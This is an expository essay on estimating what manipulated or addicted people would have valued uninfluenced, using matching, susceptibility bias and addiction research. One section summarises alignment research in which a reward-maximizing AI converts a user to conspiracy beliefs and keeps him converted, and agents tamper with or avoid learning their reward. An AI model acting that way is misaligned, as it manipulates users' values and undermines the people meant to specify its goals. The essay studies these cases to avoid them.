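# Selection into susceptibility when manipulated people are compared with uninfluenced matches

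## Comparing captured people with similar uninfluenced people

Selection into susceptibility is a source of error in estimates of what manipulated people would have valued without the manipulation. When researchers have no record of a person's earlier values, they can base the estimate on similar people whom the influence never changed. The estimate is wrong, possibly by a lot, if the people whom the influence changed already wanted different things from their matches, in ways that nobody measured. The influence might be a drug, a betting app, a political movement or a persuasive AI system. A person is *captured* if the influence has changed their values or choices, and *susceptible* if exposure would change them, whether or not the person has been exposed. *Resistant* people would not change if exposed. The *unexposed* have never encountered the influence and include both susceptible and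 resistant people.

A problem gambler known in court as RTM bet online with Sky Betting and Gaming, and later sued the company in England over its use of his personal data and the marketing it had sent him between 2017 and 2019. *Gambling with Consent* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) reports that the trial judge found he had clicked through consent notices without thinking, and that his gambling had impaired the autonomy of his choices. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). It held that a company must show a clear outward act of agreement, but need not prove what the customer was thinking. RTM has taken the question to the UK Supreme Court in *Hestview Limited and another v RTM* (2026).

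A court may be able to settle consent by looking at outward acts, but a gambler's acts can't show what someone like RTM would value sober, because the question is whether those acts reflect his values. Suppose such a man has been betting since his teens, and nobody asked him before then what he wanted from his money or his evenings. His betting record is long and detailed, but all of it dates from after the influence took hold.

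### Why anyone wants the uninfluenced values

One reason to compare captured people with similar uninfluenced people is treatment. A clinician has to know what recovery would restore, and the patient's own conduct gives conflicting evidence. Gamblers interviewed for *What to target in cognitive behavioral treatment for gambling disorder* described blocking their gambling accounts and doing without a smartphone, and one had handed their finances to a brother for a year. These choices do not by themselves establish the person's real values, since the same person also chose to place the bets.

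Welfare policy needs the same quantity. A tax or a betting limit meant to correct for bias should depend on how much people would bet without the bias. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, ran a field experiment with frequent sports bettors and found that the average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents on every dollar wagered. They also found self-control problems, though smaller ones. Americans now bet more than $100 billion a year on sports, according to Stanford IFDM, a research initiative on financial decisions, so an error in the benchmark would be expensive. (Some economists take theirs from consumers whom they believe to be unbiased, which is a form of the comparison described below.)

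Then there are AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes it, a system infers a person's reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) from behaviour and then tries to maximize it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that chatbots trained on human feedback and many recommender systems rest on similar assumptions. The usual model says that a person picks option *c* with probability

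P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]),

where U is the utility of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Fit this to a man who bets every evening and betting comes out with a high utility. Lowering β does not help much. It treats his bets as random slips, and his slips, if that is what they are, all go in one direction.

Analysing the same behaviour more closely does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any account of a person into a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into actions. Many different pairs produce identical behaviour, and preferring simpler explanations does not identify the right pair. For example, a man who loves betting and pursues it competently makes the same bets as a man who does not love it but whose planning has been overridden.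 An appendix applies this point to propaganda and drug injections.

Asking people how they feel about the influence is also an unreliable way to check for its effects. In an experiment with AI advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalizing the advice to a participant's context raised the share of decisions reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants reported feeling more influenced, but their evaluations of the AI did not detectably change, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect.

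### Two versions of one person's values

Statisticians have a notation for this kind of problem. Let V be some measure of what a person values, such as the share of a windfall he would bet. Each person has two potential versions of it: V(1), what he values once captured, and V(0), what he would value had the influence never reached him. Let W equal 1 for captured people and 0 for uninfluenced ones. The value that anyone can observe is then

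V = W · V(1) + (1 − W) · V(0).

We observe only V(1) for the gambler and only V(0) for his non-gambling neighbour. We can never observe both for one person, which the statistician Paul Holland named the "fundamental problem of causal inference". In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) trace the framework to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on experiments and Donald Rubin's extension of it to data without randomization.

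Their own subject is a job-training programme, where the aim is the average effect on those who took part:

E[V(1) − V(0) | W = 1] = E[V | W = 1] − E[V(0) | W = 1].

Evaluators can calculate the first term on the right directly from the data. The second, the average that participants would have shown without the programme, is counterfactual, and evaluators estimate it only to subtract it from the first. With captured people, the second term is itself the quantity of interest. The estimate therefore does not need V(1), which is an awkward idea for a resistant person, whom the influence would never capture.

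If somebody had measured the gambler's values before he started betting, most of this apparatus would be less necessary. A researcher could compare the old measurement with the new one. The comparison would be imperfect, since people change between eighteen and forty with or without betting, but the researcher could correct for ordinary drift by looking at how uninfluenced people changed over the same years. The baseline would also be the best single trait to match on. And it would allow what Imbens and Xu call a placebo test, which runs the whole comparison on an outcome from before the treatment, where the true effect has to be zero. A gap in that test would be a sign that the groups differed from the start.

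People's memories of their earlier lives are a poor basis for comparison. Gamblers quoted in *Longing for the Past and Longing for the Future* recalled that life had been calmer before and that they had been closer to family and friends. That may well be true, but they were still in trouble when they recalled it, and the contrast with the present could have made the past seem better than it was.

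### The same question in AI value learning

Much of the recent interest in V(0) comes from researchers who worry that an AI system will alter people's values while learning them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function can change, partly in response to what the AI does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 at first and at +100 once converted. If the system maximizes Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment, converting him loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so conversion is its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps.

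In a variant closer to the gambler's case, the system first learns Bob's rewards when he is already a conspiracy theorist, then optimizes for those. It keeps him converted, and converts him again if he drifts back to his old views. Retraining may not help, since the converted Bob may repeat that he is happy as he is.

Carroll and colleagues observe that saying a system influenced someone requires answering "relative to what?" Their answer is the *natural reward evolution*, the way the person's reward function would have developed had the system done nothing. This is V(0) followed through time. One of the eight objectives they compare scores outcomes by these natural reward functions. Each of the eight, including this one, either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They also admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define in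 practice.

An earlier proposal had the AI learn the counterfactual itself. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine telling an AI to maximize whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could write one there itself. If it is instead told to maximize the function that *would have been* written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by tampering, because a forged function carries no information about the one that would otherwise have been there.

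One test of the idea used a small simulated grid, where an agent could learn from either parent whether to become a banker (easy, worth 10) or a doctor (hard, worth 1). In one run, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking and took the banker's money, scoring a nominal 4.9 but −0.1 under the correct reward function. The counterfactual agent went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. It could do so because the set-up already specified what the parents would say, whereas nobody has the equivalent information about a man who has been betting for twenty years.

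Later work has mostly refined the choice of baseline. For recommender systems, where a designer can simulate alternatives, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) used a recommender that picks at random as an approximation to having none. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cap how far a system may move people's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them, but leave the choice of baseline open. They add that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where existing preferences already encode harm, such as in addiction. If the gambler installed an AI assistant last month, removing it restores the preferences of a man who was already addicted. His V(0) requires removing the betting, and it has to be estimated from something other than his own history.

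### Matching, step by step

Matching compares captured people with similar uninfluenced people. The aim is to come as close as possible to a randomized experiment by finding groups with similar measured characteristics (Stuart, 2010, *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*). The simplest version is exact matching.

A researcher first picks the traits to match on, written X. They have to be traits that the influence could not have altered. Age and parents' schooling are safe. Present income and marital status are not, for a long-term gambler, because gambling may have cost him both; matching him to a divorced man in debt who has never bet would build part of the damage into the estimate of his undamaged values. Next, for each captured person, the researcher finds one or more uninfluenced people with the same X and records what they value. The average of those answers over all the captured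 people is the estimate:

E{ E[V | W = 0, X] | W = 1 }.

The inner part is the average value among uninfluenced people with given traits, and the outer part weights those averages by how common the traits are among captured people.

In an invented example, a hundred captured gamblers say they would bet an average of £45 of a £100 windfall. Seventy of them are under thirty. Among uninfluenced people, those under thirty would bet £10 on average and older people £4. Weighting these averages by the captured group's age mix gives a matched estimate of 0.7 × £10 + 0.3 × £4 = £8.20. If only a fifth of the uninfluenced group is under thirty, its plain average is £5.20, and the £3 difference is due to age alone.

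Exact matching becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations and twenty make more than a million, so most gamblers would have no exact counterpart. The standard remedy is the *propensity score*, the probability of being captured given one's traits, e(X) = Pr(W = 1 | X), which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983. The researcher estimates it from the data and pairs people whose scores are close. Exact matches always share a score, as Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes, but people who share a score can have quite different traits. For example, the people with a score of 20% might include young men with little schooling and older women whose fathers gambled. One in five people of each type is captured, so the captured and the uninfluenced people at that score contain the same mix of types. Matching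 on the score therefore balances all the measured traits at once, on average, but it doesn't balance traits left out of the score.

The comparison gives an average for a group. The £10 for the under-thirties could come from ten people who would each bet £10, or from nine who would bet nothing and one who would bet £100. If the assumptions below hold, the matched people show the spread of bets as well as the average, but not where in that spread a particular gambler would have been. That is enough for a policymaker setting a tax, but it gives a therapist, or an AI assistant serving one person, only a starting guess about the patient or user.

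### Overlap and unconfoundedness

The estimate recovers the average V(0) of captured people if two conditions hold. One is *overlap*, Pr(W = 1 | X) < 1, which means that for every kind of captured person there are some uninfluenced people of the same kind. If every young man in a certain town joined the movement, there would be no uninfluenced young men from that town to compare them with. Researchers can check overlap in the data, and they commonly drop captured people who have no counterpart. The average then covers fewer people and may leave out those whom the influence affected most. Overlap would be very hard to achieve for an AI product that nearly everybody uses.

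*Unconfoundedness* is the harder condition. In symbols it is

W ⊥ V(0) | X,

which means that among people with the same measured traits, knowing who was captured says nothing further about what they would have valued uninfluenced. If two men match on everything in X and one is a gambler, the gambler's V(0) must be no more likely to be high or low than his counterpart's. The data cannot confirm this, because the V(0) of captured people is exactly what is missing from them.

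A better estimator does not fix the comparison either. Imbens and Xu review alternatives to matching, including regression, weighting by the propensity score, and "doubly robust" methods, which stay accurate in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity score model is right. All of them adjust only for measured traits. If unconfoundedness fails, their estimates can agree closely and still be wrong about the counterfactual average.

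We have a particular reason to doubt the condition when the "treatment" is capture. To be captured, a person must both meet the influence and give way to it. Chance could decide who meets it, as when a betting firm mails its free offers to addresses drawn at random. But giving way depends on what the person is like, and an appetite for risk that makes someone easy to capture may also have shaped what they would have wanted without the influence.

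## How susceptibility biases the comparison

Think of meeting the influence and giving way to it as two gates. Let D equal 1 for people who have met the influence and S equal 1 for people who are susceptible to it. Then

W = D · S,

and the uninfluenced people, those with W = 0, are a mixture of resistant people who met the influence and unexposed people of both types. The susceptible ones among the unexposed are the best stand-ins for captured people, but nobody can tell them apart from the resistant people around them.

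Epidemiologists have used similar types for decades. In 1986 Sander Greenland and James Robins divided people by how they would respond to an exposure. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* lists these types as doomed, immune, and two kinds of susceptible. Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, give the example of a school that offers tutoring to randomly chosen students. All of them attend one session a week, and some choose to attend a second. Whether a student would attend twice if offered tutoring is a fact about that student even if the school never makes the offer, so Feller and colleagues treat it as a fixed characteristic, like sex. Among students who got no offer, neither type receives tutoring.

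The traits that predict exposure can differ from those that predict dependence after exposure. *Leveraging genome-wide data to investigate differences between opioid use vs. opioid dependence* (Polimanti, Walters and colleagues, 2020) compared 4,503 people dependent on opioids with 4,173 who had taken opioids without becoming dependent and 32,500 who had never taken them. It used polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic influences on a trait. Among people who were not dependent, a higher score for risk tolerance was associated with having taken opioids (p = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵), but a higher score for neuroticism was not (p = 0.67). Among people who had taken opioids, a higher neuroticism score was associated with dependence (p = 0.002), while the association for risk tolerance fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Opioids do not change inherited genes, so the drug cannot have caused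 these differences. However, a single dose counted as exposure, and someone who took painkillers for a week without becoming dependent may still be susceptible.

Whatever draws people to an influence may also make them give way to it. Fowler, Lifford and colleagues (2007) allowed for this possibility in *Exploring the relationship between genetic and environmental influences on initiation and progression*, a study of 1,214 pairs of young twins. They modelled starting on alcohol, cigarettes or marijuana and moving on to heavier use as two related stages.

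### The error in a population of 1,000

Consider a hypothetical population of 200 susceptible and 800 resistant people. If uninfluenced, 60 of the susceptible people and 480 of the resistant people would endorse option A, such as putting a windfall into savings. Capture makes a person reject A. Provided exposure is unrelated to endorsement within each type, 30% of captured people would have endorsed A if uninfluenced.

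A researcher who compares captured people with resistant people gets 60%, which is twice the truth. The gap between the truth and the estimate is

E[V(0) | S = 1] − E[V(0) | S = 0] = 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30,

where V(0) is 1 for people who would endorse A and 0 for the rest.

We can also write this gap as a covariance, which makes it clearer when the gap disappears. Call the two averages m₁ (susceptible) and m₀ (resistant), and let p be the susceptible share of the population. Then

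cov(V(0), S) = E[V(0) · S] − E[V(0)] · E[S]
= p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]
= p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

and dividing by p(1 − p) gives

m₁ − m₀ = cov(V(0), S) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, the covariance is 0.06 − 0.54 × 0.2 = −0.048 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the error is again −0.30. The error is zero only if susceptibility and uninfluenced values are uncorrelated, and a larger sample does not reduce it. When susceptibility is rare, even a small covariance can produce a large error. If only 20 people in 1,000 were susceptible, a covariance of about −0.006 would produce the same 30-point error.

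Someone who resists manipulation can still be a good comparator. *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) defines confounding as a difference between the average outcome the exposed group would have had without the exposure and the average outcome in the comparison group. The two groups may respond differently to the exposure, as long as they would have had the same average outcome without it. For example, a man who resists betting because the flashing lights give him a headache may be a good match for a gambler.

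It is doubtful that most resistance is like that. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study a milder influence, the way a choice is presented. In their illustration, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, 40% would share either way, 35% would refuse either way, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 53% prefer to share. The choices of the other 25% do not reveal their preferences.

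Goldin and Reck show that using the consistent people to represent everybody gives an error that depends on the covariance between preference and consistency. This is the formula above with resistance in place of susceptibility and the whole population as the target. They suggest two possible sources of the covariance. A background characteristic such as education may affect both what people prefer and how easily the default sways them. Alternatively, resisting the default may take effort that people make only when they care enough about the outcome. If people who want to refuse tend to feel strongly and people who want to share care little, the consistent group will contain too many refusers. Goldin and Reck conclude that independence is "likely to fail in many applications".

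The effort account is more worrying for captured people. A man who badly wants to save for a house has more reason to try to resist a betting app than a man with no such plan. Resistant people would then be keener on saving than susceptible people because wanting to save is part of what made them resistant. Matching on education would not remove that difference.

### When the error exaggerates the change and when it hides it

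The error in V(0) is the same whatever capture does to people, but its effect on the apparent change depends on whether capture raises or lowers endorsement. In the example, capture lowers susceptible people's endorsement of A from 30% to zero, but comparing them with resistant people shows a fall of 60 points. The error doubles the apparent change because susceptible people were already less likely than resistant people to endorse A, and capture lowered their endorsement further.

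Suppose instead that the influence had raised endorsement among captured people from 30% to 60%, the same rate as their matches. The same comparison would show no change. If it had raised endorsement only to 45%, the comparison would show a fall of 15 points, even though endorsement had risen by 15. A strict religious movement that recruits heavy drinkers could easily produce this pattern. Its members might end up drinking about as much as their neighbours, and a researcher who matched them with those neighbours would conclude that the movement had not changed their drinking.

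Comparing people addicted to betting with their neighbours probably exaggerates how much the addiction changed their appetite for risk, if they liked risk more than their neighbours to begin with. A therapist who used the neighbours as a baseline would then try to make a patient more cautious than he had ever been.

### Choosing whom to compare with

People who were never exposed to the influence are better comparators in the example, because some of them are susceptible. If exposure were random, the unexposed group would have the same make-up as the whole population, and 54% of it would endorse A, which is still 24 points too high. Four fifths of the group are resistant, so the error is four fifths as large as it would be with an entirely resistant group.

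People usually have some say in what they are exposed to. Suppose that 75% of susceptible people and 25% of resistant people seek out the influence. The unexposed group then consists of 50 susceptible people, 15 of whom endorse A, and 600 resistant people, 360 of whom endorse it. The estimate is 375 out of 650, or 57.7%, so using the unexposed group loses most of its advantage over using only resistant comparators.

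The right comparison group for captured people is the unexposed people who would have given way if exposed, 30% of whom would endorse A in the example. *GEEPERs* (2022) uses the example of students who ask for hints in a teaching program. The right comparison group for them is the students without access to hints who would have asked for them if they could.

People who met the influence and resisted it are sometimes better comparators than unexposed people. Suppose the totals stay the same, but 30% of the 200 resistant people who seek exposure endorse A, compared with 70% of the 600 who stay away. Comparing captured people with those who met the influence and resisted now gives exactly the right answer, 30%, whereas using the unexposed group gives 66.9%. The better comparison depends on whether exposure or susceptibility is associated with different values, and the researcher usually doesn't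 know which.

Geneticists who study opioid addiction face this choice. *Optimizing Control Definitions in Opioid Use Disorder Genetic Research* (Niarchou, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,981 patients who had an opioid use disorder with two groups of about 136,000 patients each. One group had received a few opioid prescriptions without developing a disorder, and the other had not been screened for opioid use. The odds of tobacco use disorder were 18.33 times as high among the addicted patients as in the unscreened group, but 10.47 times as high as in the exposed group. For alcohol use disorder, the ratios were 11.86 and 9.18. Some of these conditions may result from the addiction, so the ratios don't measure how people differed beforehand. But they show how much the answer can depend on the comparison group, even though 83% of the unscreened patients turned out to have an opioid prescription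 on record. The genetic results barely differed between the two comparisons, though the genetic samples were small.

Niarchou and colleagues point out a drawback of each group. Requiring exposure could select people whose genes make them likely to need painkillers but unlikely to become addicted. People who have never had a prescription may be less prone to chronic pain.

One compromise, using only unexposed people who could have met the influence, can increase the bias. If a second town has the same mix of people as the first but the influence is not available there, pooling the unexposed people of both towns gives an estimate of 55.5%. Dropping the second town because its people had no chance of exposure raises the estimate back to 57.7%. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* explains the general problem, known as bias amplification. If the reason some people had no chance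 of exposure is unrelated to the outcome, leaving them out can magnify whatever bias remains.

A comparison with recovered people may still be biased. A former gambler was certainly susceptible and is no longer betting, but the people who recover may not be typical of those who were susceptible. Suppose that all 200 susceptible people in the example are captured, and that half of the 60 who would have endorsed A recover, along with a quarter of the other 140. Even if recovery restores each person's original values exactly, 30 of the 65 recovered people endorse A, which is 46% instead of the 30% among all susceptible people. Recovery may not restore those values exactly, since someone who has lost a house to betting may value savings more than if he had never bet. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* describes a related problem, in which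 an exposure removes people from the group under study, for example by killing them, and those who remain become steadily less representative. The same would happen if gamblers died or lost touch before a researcher found them.

### Why balanced traits do not show that bias is absent

The example so far involves no matching. Suppose the researcher can measure a trait that is correlated with susceptibility, such as having left school early. In the example, 150 of the 200 susceptible people and 200 of the 800 resistant people have this trait. Within each type, the trait is unrelated to endorsing A.

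Matching resistant people to captured people on whether they left school early leaves the error unchanged. Three quarters of captured people left school early, so the researcher gives three quarters of the weight to resistant people who also did. Resistant people endorse A at a rate of 60% whether or not they left school early, so the estimate stays at 60% even though the groups are now perfectly balanced on this trait.

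With randomly unexposed people, matching helps a little. Among the 350 people with the trait, 45 susceptible and 120 resistant people endorse A, or 47.1%. Among the 650 without it, the figure is 57.7%. The matched estimate is

0.75 × 47.1% + 0.25 × 57.7% = 49.8%.

Matching on the trait improves the comparison by raising the susceptible share of the comparison group, since 43% of people with the trait are susceptible, compared with 8% of people without it. But most of the comparison group is still resistant.

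| Comparison group | Unmatched estimate | Matched on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant people | 60% | 60% |
| Unexposed, by chance | 54% | 49.8% |
| Unexposed, after people choose | 57.7% | 55.3% |
| Truth for captured people | 30% | 30% |

Statisticians can use the trait more directly by estimating each person's probability of being susceptible from people who met the influence, then weighting the unexposed people by that probability. Feller and colleagues call it the *principal score*. In the example, the weighting gives 49.8% again because it uses the same trait. The method is right only if susceptible and resistant people with the same measured traits have the same average V(0). Feller and colleagues call this condition "weak principal ignorability" and warn that, despite its name, it could be hard to justify. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) notes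 that it resembles the usual assumption behind matching, with a hidden type in place of the treatment.

Knowing how many people are susceptible is not enough either. A researcher who knows that a fifth of the unexposed are susceptible still needs more information, of the kind randomized exposure can provide, to work out how the 54% divides between the types. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) makes the same point about the analogous groups in clinical trials.

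*Assignment-Control Plots* (2021) uses simulated data with a hidden confounder to show that close matches on measured traits can still give biased estimates. Two different matching methods produced pairs that looked very close on everything measured, but the people within them still differed systematically on the hidden trait. Readers may therefore be wrongly reassured by a good match in the table of traits before and after matching that researchers commonly report.

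Matching on one more trait can even make an estimate worse. Suppose instead that leaving school early is associated with endorsing A. Among susceptible people, 55 of the 150 with the trait endorse A, as do 5 of the 50 without it. Among resistant people, 160 of the 200 with the trait endorse A, as do 320 of the 600 without it. The totals and the true value are the same as before, but matching resistant people on the trait now gives an estimate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 53.3% = 73.3%, compared with 60% without matching.

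Two errors had partly cancelled. Captured people more often had a trait that goes with endorsing A, and they also differed in some hidden way that made them endorse it less. Matching on the trait removed the first error, which had been offsetting the second. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, work through this kind of cancellation with one observed and one unobserved confounder, and *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking* distinguishes it from the amplification described above. Researchers therefore can't assume that each added trait brings them closer to the truth, or that a large change in the estimate is a sign of progress, though this isn't a reason to match on fewer traits.

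### Traits that the influence has altered

Debt, unlike leaving school early, can result from betting. Suppose that 80 of the 800 resistant people are in debt, and that A is endorsed by 24 of those 80 and by 456 of the other 720. Suppose also that betting has put three quarters of the captured people in debt. If resistant people are matched to captured people on present debt, the proportion of the matched resistant people who endorse A is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 63.3% = 38.3%.

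That is closer to 30% than the unmatched figure is, but only by luck. If susceptible people had been no different from resistant ones, with 60% of them endorsing A, the unmatched comparison would have been exactly right, and matching on debt would have introduced an error of almost 22 points.

The comparison is biased because the match pairs people who are not alike. Matching on debt, for example, pairs gamblers who owe a given amount after years of betting with people who owe the same amount without betting. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the same point about survival. If a treatment keeps weak patients alive, the surviving treated patients will be weaker on average than the surviving untreated ones, so comparing survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is.

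A further problem arises if an unmeasured trait, such as carelessness with money, also leads to debt. People who are deep in debt but have never bet may well be careless with money, whereas a gambler may have been careful until he started betting. Matching on debt therefore pairs someone who was careful with someone careless, even if gamblers and other people were equally careful to begin with. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* shows that the same thing can happen in a randomized experiment, using the example of a treatment that alters participants' religiosity, which is measured afterwards. If a religious education in childhood affects both religiosity and the outcome, adjusting for religiosity creates an association between treatment and outcome even when the treatment has no effect.

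*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for such traits "almost always a bad idea" and warns that researchers can do it without noticing. A study of how education affects wages adjusts for employment if it includes only people who have jobs. A study that recruited both its gamblers and its comparators through a debt advice service would likewise adjust for use of that service.

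*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) finds that, in studies that compare changes over time, adjusting for a trait measured after treatment can be harmless, harmful or the only option available, depending on what causes what. For captured people, the most difficult case is a trait like risk tolerance. It may be the best available clue to who was susceptible, but twenty years of betting may well have changed it. Leaving it out keeps the hidden bias, while matching on its present value risks treating an effect of betting as part of the man's original character.

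### When the susceptible trait is itself a value

Love of risk may have made a man susceptible to betting, and he may also value it in himself. It can therefore seem that a researcher has to choose between removing it as a confounder and preserving it as part of the person.

For matching, these are the same thing. To remove confounding by love of risk, the researcher looks for uninfluenced people who love risk as much as the gambler did before he bet. Their answers reflect that love of risk, and so does the estimate. Comparing him with cautious people would remove it from the estimate. In the population of 1,000, suppose that all the susceptible people love risk and none of the resistant people do. Matching unexposed people on their love of risk before any betting would then give exactly 30%, because no resistant person would match any of the manipulated people.

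The disagreement is about whether the trait deserves to be preserved. Some people would call a strong love of risk a flaw in the man's judgement, much like the addiction itself. Goldin and Reck's method requires a similar judgement at the start, about which features of a situation count as a mere frame. The season changes whether someone would rather have hot chocolate or ice cream, so choosing differently in winter and summer is not a framing effect. Impatience is less clear. When people choose differently because one of the payments is immediate, an economist can use the same choices to judge their welfare by the short-term view, which counts the extra impatience, or by the long-term view, which leaves it out.

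V(0) includes whatever impatience or love of risk the man would have had without betting. A clinician may prefer to ask what he would want if he were also more patient. That can be a reasonable question, but it concerns an improved version of him and needs its own justification. Comparing him with patient people would unintentionally answer that question while appearing to estimate V(0).

Goldin and Reck also mention a more radical position, that people whose choices vary with the frame have no preferences worth counting. On this view there would be nothing to estimate for captured people, and the analysis would stop at the 60% among resistant people. This has some appeal for defaults, which many people accept because they don't care either way, but it is much less convincing for addiction. The 60 susceptible people who would have saved the windfall had a view about it, and the fact that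 a betting app changed that view doesn't show that they never held it.

The problem is hardest when an earlier influence produced the trait. Suppose a man loves risk because his father took him to the races every Saturday. If the influence being studied is a betting app, his love of risk belongs in V(0), and his matches should be people who also grew up going to the races but never opened an account. If the influence is gambling as a whole, his matches should be people who never saw a race. These two groups may want different things, so the researcher has to decide which influence to imagine absent before matching anyone.

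## What addiction studies show about differences before use

The population of 1,000 and the 30-point gap between its susceptible and resistant members were invented. Drug research can show whether such gaps exist in real life, because several large studies tested thousands of children before most of them had tried any drug, then tracked who did. These studies have the baseline that is missing for a man who has been betting since his teens. But trying a cigarette is far from becoming addicted, and few of the studies measured anything that could be called a value.

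### How future smokers valued later rewards

The measured trait closest to a value is *delay discounting*, which is how steeply a reward loses worth for someone as it moves further into the future. Researchers usually describe it with the formula

present worth = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the sum on offer, D is the delay in days and k is the person's discounting rate. A higher k means more impatience.

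Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, used data from IMAGEN, a study of adolescents at eight sites in England, Ireland, France and Germany. The 1,668 participants each completed a choice task in at least two of four sessions, at ages 14, 16, 18 and 22. In each session, they made 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. The share who had never smoked fell from 75% at the first session to 24% at the last, when 20% smoked daily.

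People who discounted delayed rewards more steeply were more likely to start smoking. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the discount rate, k, raised the rate of moving from never smoking to occasional smoking by 7% (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). One unit is a large difference. To someone with the average k for 14-year-olds, £100 due in a month is worth about £78 today, while to someone one unit higher it is worth about £56.

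By a rough calculation, this would bias a matched estimate only slightly. If log k follows a bell curve with the spread seen at 14, people who were just starting to smoke would have been about a tenth of a standard deviation more impatient than the never-smokers around them. They would have valued the £100 at £75, compared with £78 for the never-smokers. A researcher who used typical never-smokers to estimate the new smokers' uninfluenced discounting would therefore be wrong by £3.

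Other studies found a difference in the same direction. Barlow, McKee and colleagues (2016), in *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking*, reviewed three that followed people over time, and in all three the steeper discounters were more likely to take up smoking. In one, of 947 adolescents, each standard deviation of discounting raised the odds of starting by 11%. The IMAGEN result is also about 11% when converted to standard deviations.

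Dali and colleagues conclude that discounting predicts first smoking but not the move from occasional to daily smoking. The second step matters more here because daily smokers are closer to being captured than occasional smokers are. But the estimated increase for that step was 9%, slightly larger than for the first, with an interval from −1% to 21%. That estimate is too imprecise to show that discounting affects only who encounters the influence and not who gives way to it.

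Smoking might also make people more impatient. Dali and colleagues found no sign of this, and note that the study of 947 adolescents found none either. But their estimate for the effect of increasing smoking on the trend in discounting was −4.73, with an interval from −14.28 to 4.83, so their study could easily have missed a real effect. In addition, most of their daily smokers smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day.

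Barlow and colleagues mention a study in which smokers who had quit discounted less steeply a year later. There are also signs that a short spell of withdrawal makes smokers discount more steeply, although an earlier review of six experiments found mixed results. If both effects are real, part of a smoker's impatience depends on when he last had a cigarette and could fade if he stopped for good.

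Former smokers would still be poor stand-ins for current smokers, for the same reason as recovered gamblers. In three studies of quitting, smokers who discounted delayed rewards more steeply were more likely to relapse.

Genetic evidence also points to differences before use. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) reports that twin studies attribute between 35% and 62% of the variation in discounting to genes. In its own analysis of 134,935 customers of 23andMe, genetic variants associated with steeper discounting also tended to be associated with taking up smoking (a genetic correlation of 0.32). However, the same correlation could arise if some variants made people smoke and smoking then made them impatient, and a heritable trait can still change during life. Discounting had a stronger genetic correlation with educational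 attainment, at −0.57, so matching on education might remove part of the difference.

### Brain scans of children who had not yet started

The largest study of children before drug use is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which enrolled almost 12,000 American children aged about nine or ten. *Neuroanatomical Variability and Substance Use Initiation in Late Childhood and Early Adolescence* (Miller, Baranger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9,804 of them, comparing the 3,460 who used any substance before the age of 15 with the 6,344 who did not. The users had slightly larger brains, with a thinner cortex at the front and a thicker one elsewhere.

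Researchers have often interpreted a thin frontal cortex in drug users as damage from the drug. Miller and colleagues could check this interpretation because they had brain scans from the start of the study. They excluded the 2,257 children who had already used a substance by then, which left 1,203 who started later. Of the 21 associations that had passed their strictest statistical test, 14 were still significant. Some of the other seven may have lost significance only because the analysis excluded two thirds of the users.

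The brains of some future users differed slightly before use. The standardized effects were about 0.05 or smaller, so early use accounts for at most a quarter of one percent of the variation between children. About 90% of the users had tried alcohol, and a sip was enough to count. Brain volume is also only distantly related to values, and nobody can tell from a scan whether a ten-year-old will grow up to prefer saving to betting.

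Family background may explain part of the difference. Among the users whose parents reported an income, 15% came from households with at least $200,000 a year, compared with just under 10% of the other children. Miller and colleagues chose not to adjust for income because family circumstances may help explain the association, rather than being only a nuisance variable.

Children who had tried tobacco showed the opposite pattern. Dai, Doucet and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Assessments of Neurocognitive Performance and Brain Structure*, found that 116 such children in the ABCD Study had lower scores on vocabulary and other tests, and a smaller cortical surface. They described the result as impaired brain development. They adjusted for factors including puberty, parental monitoring and school environment, but not for family income.

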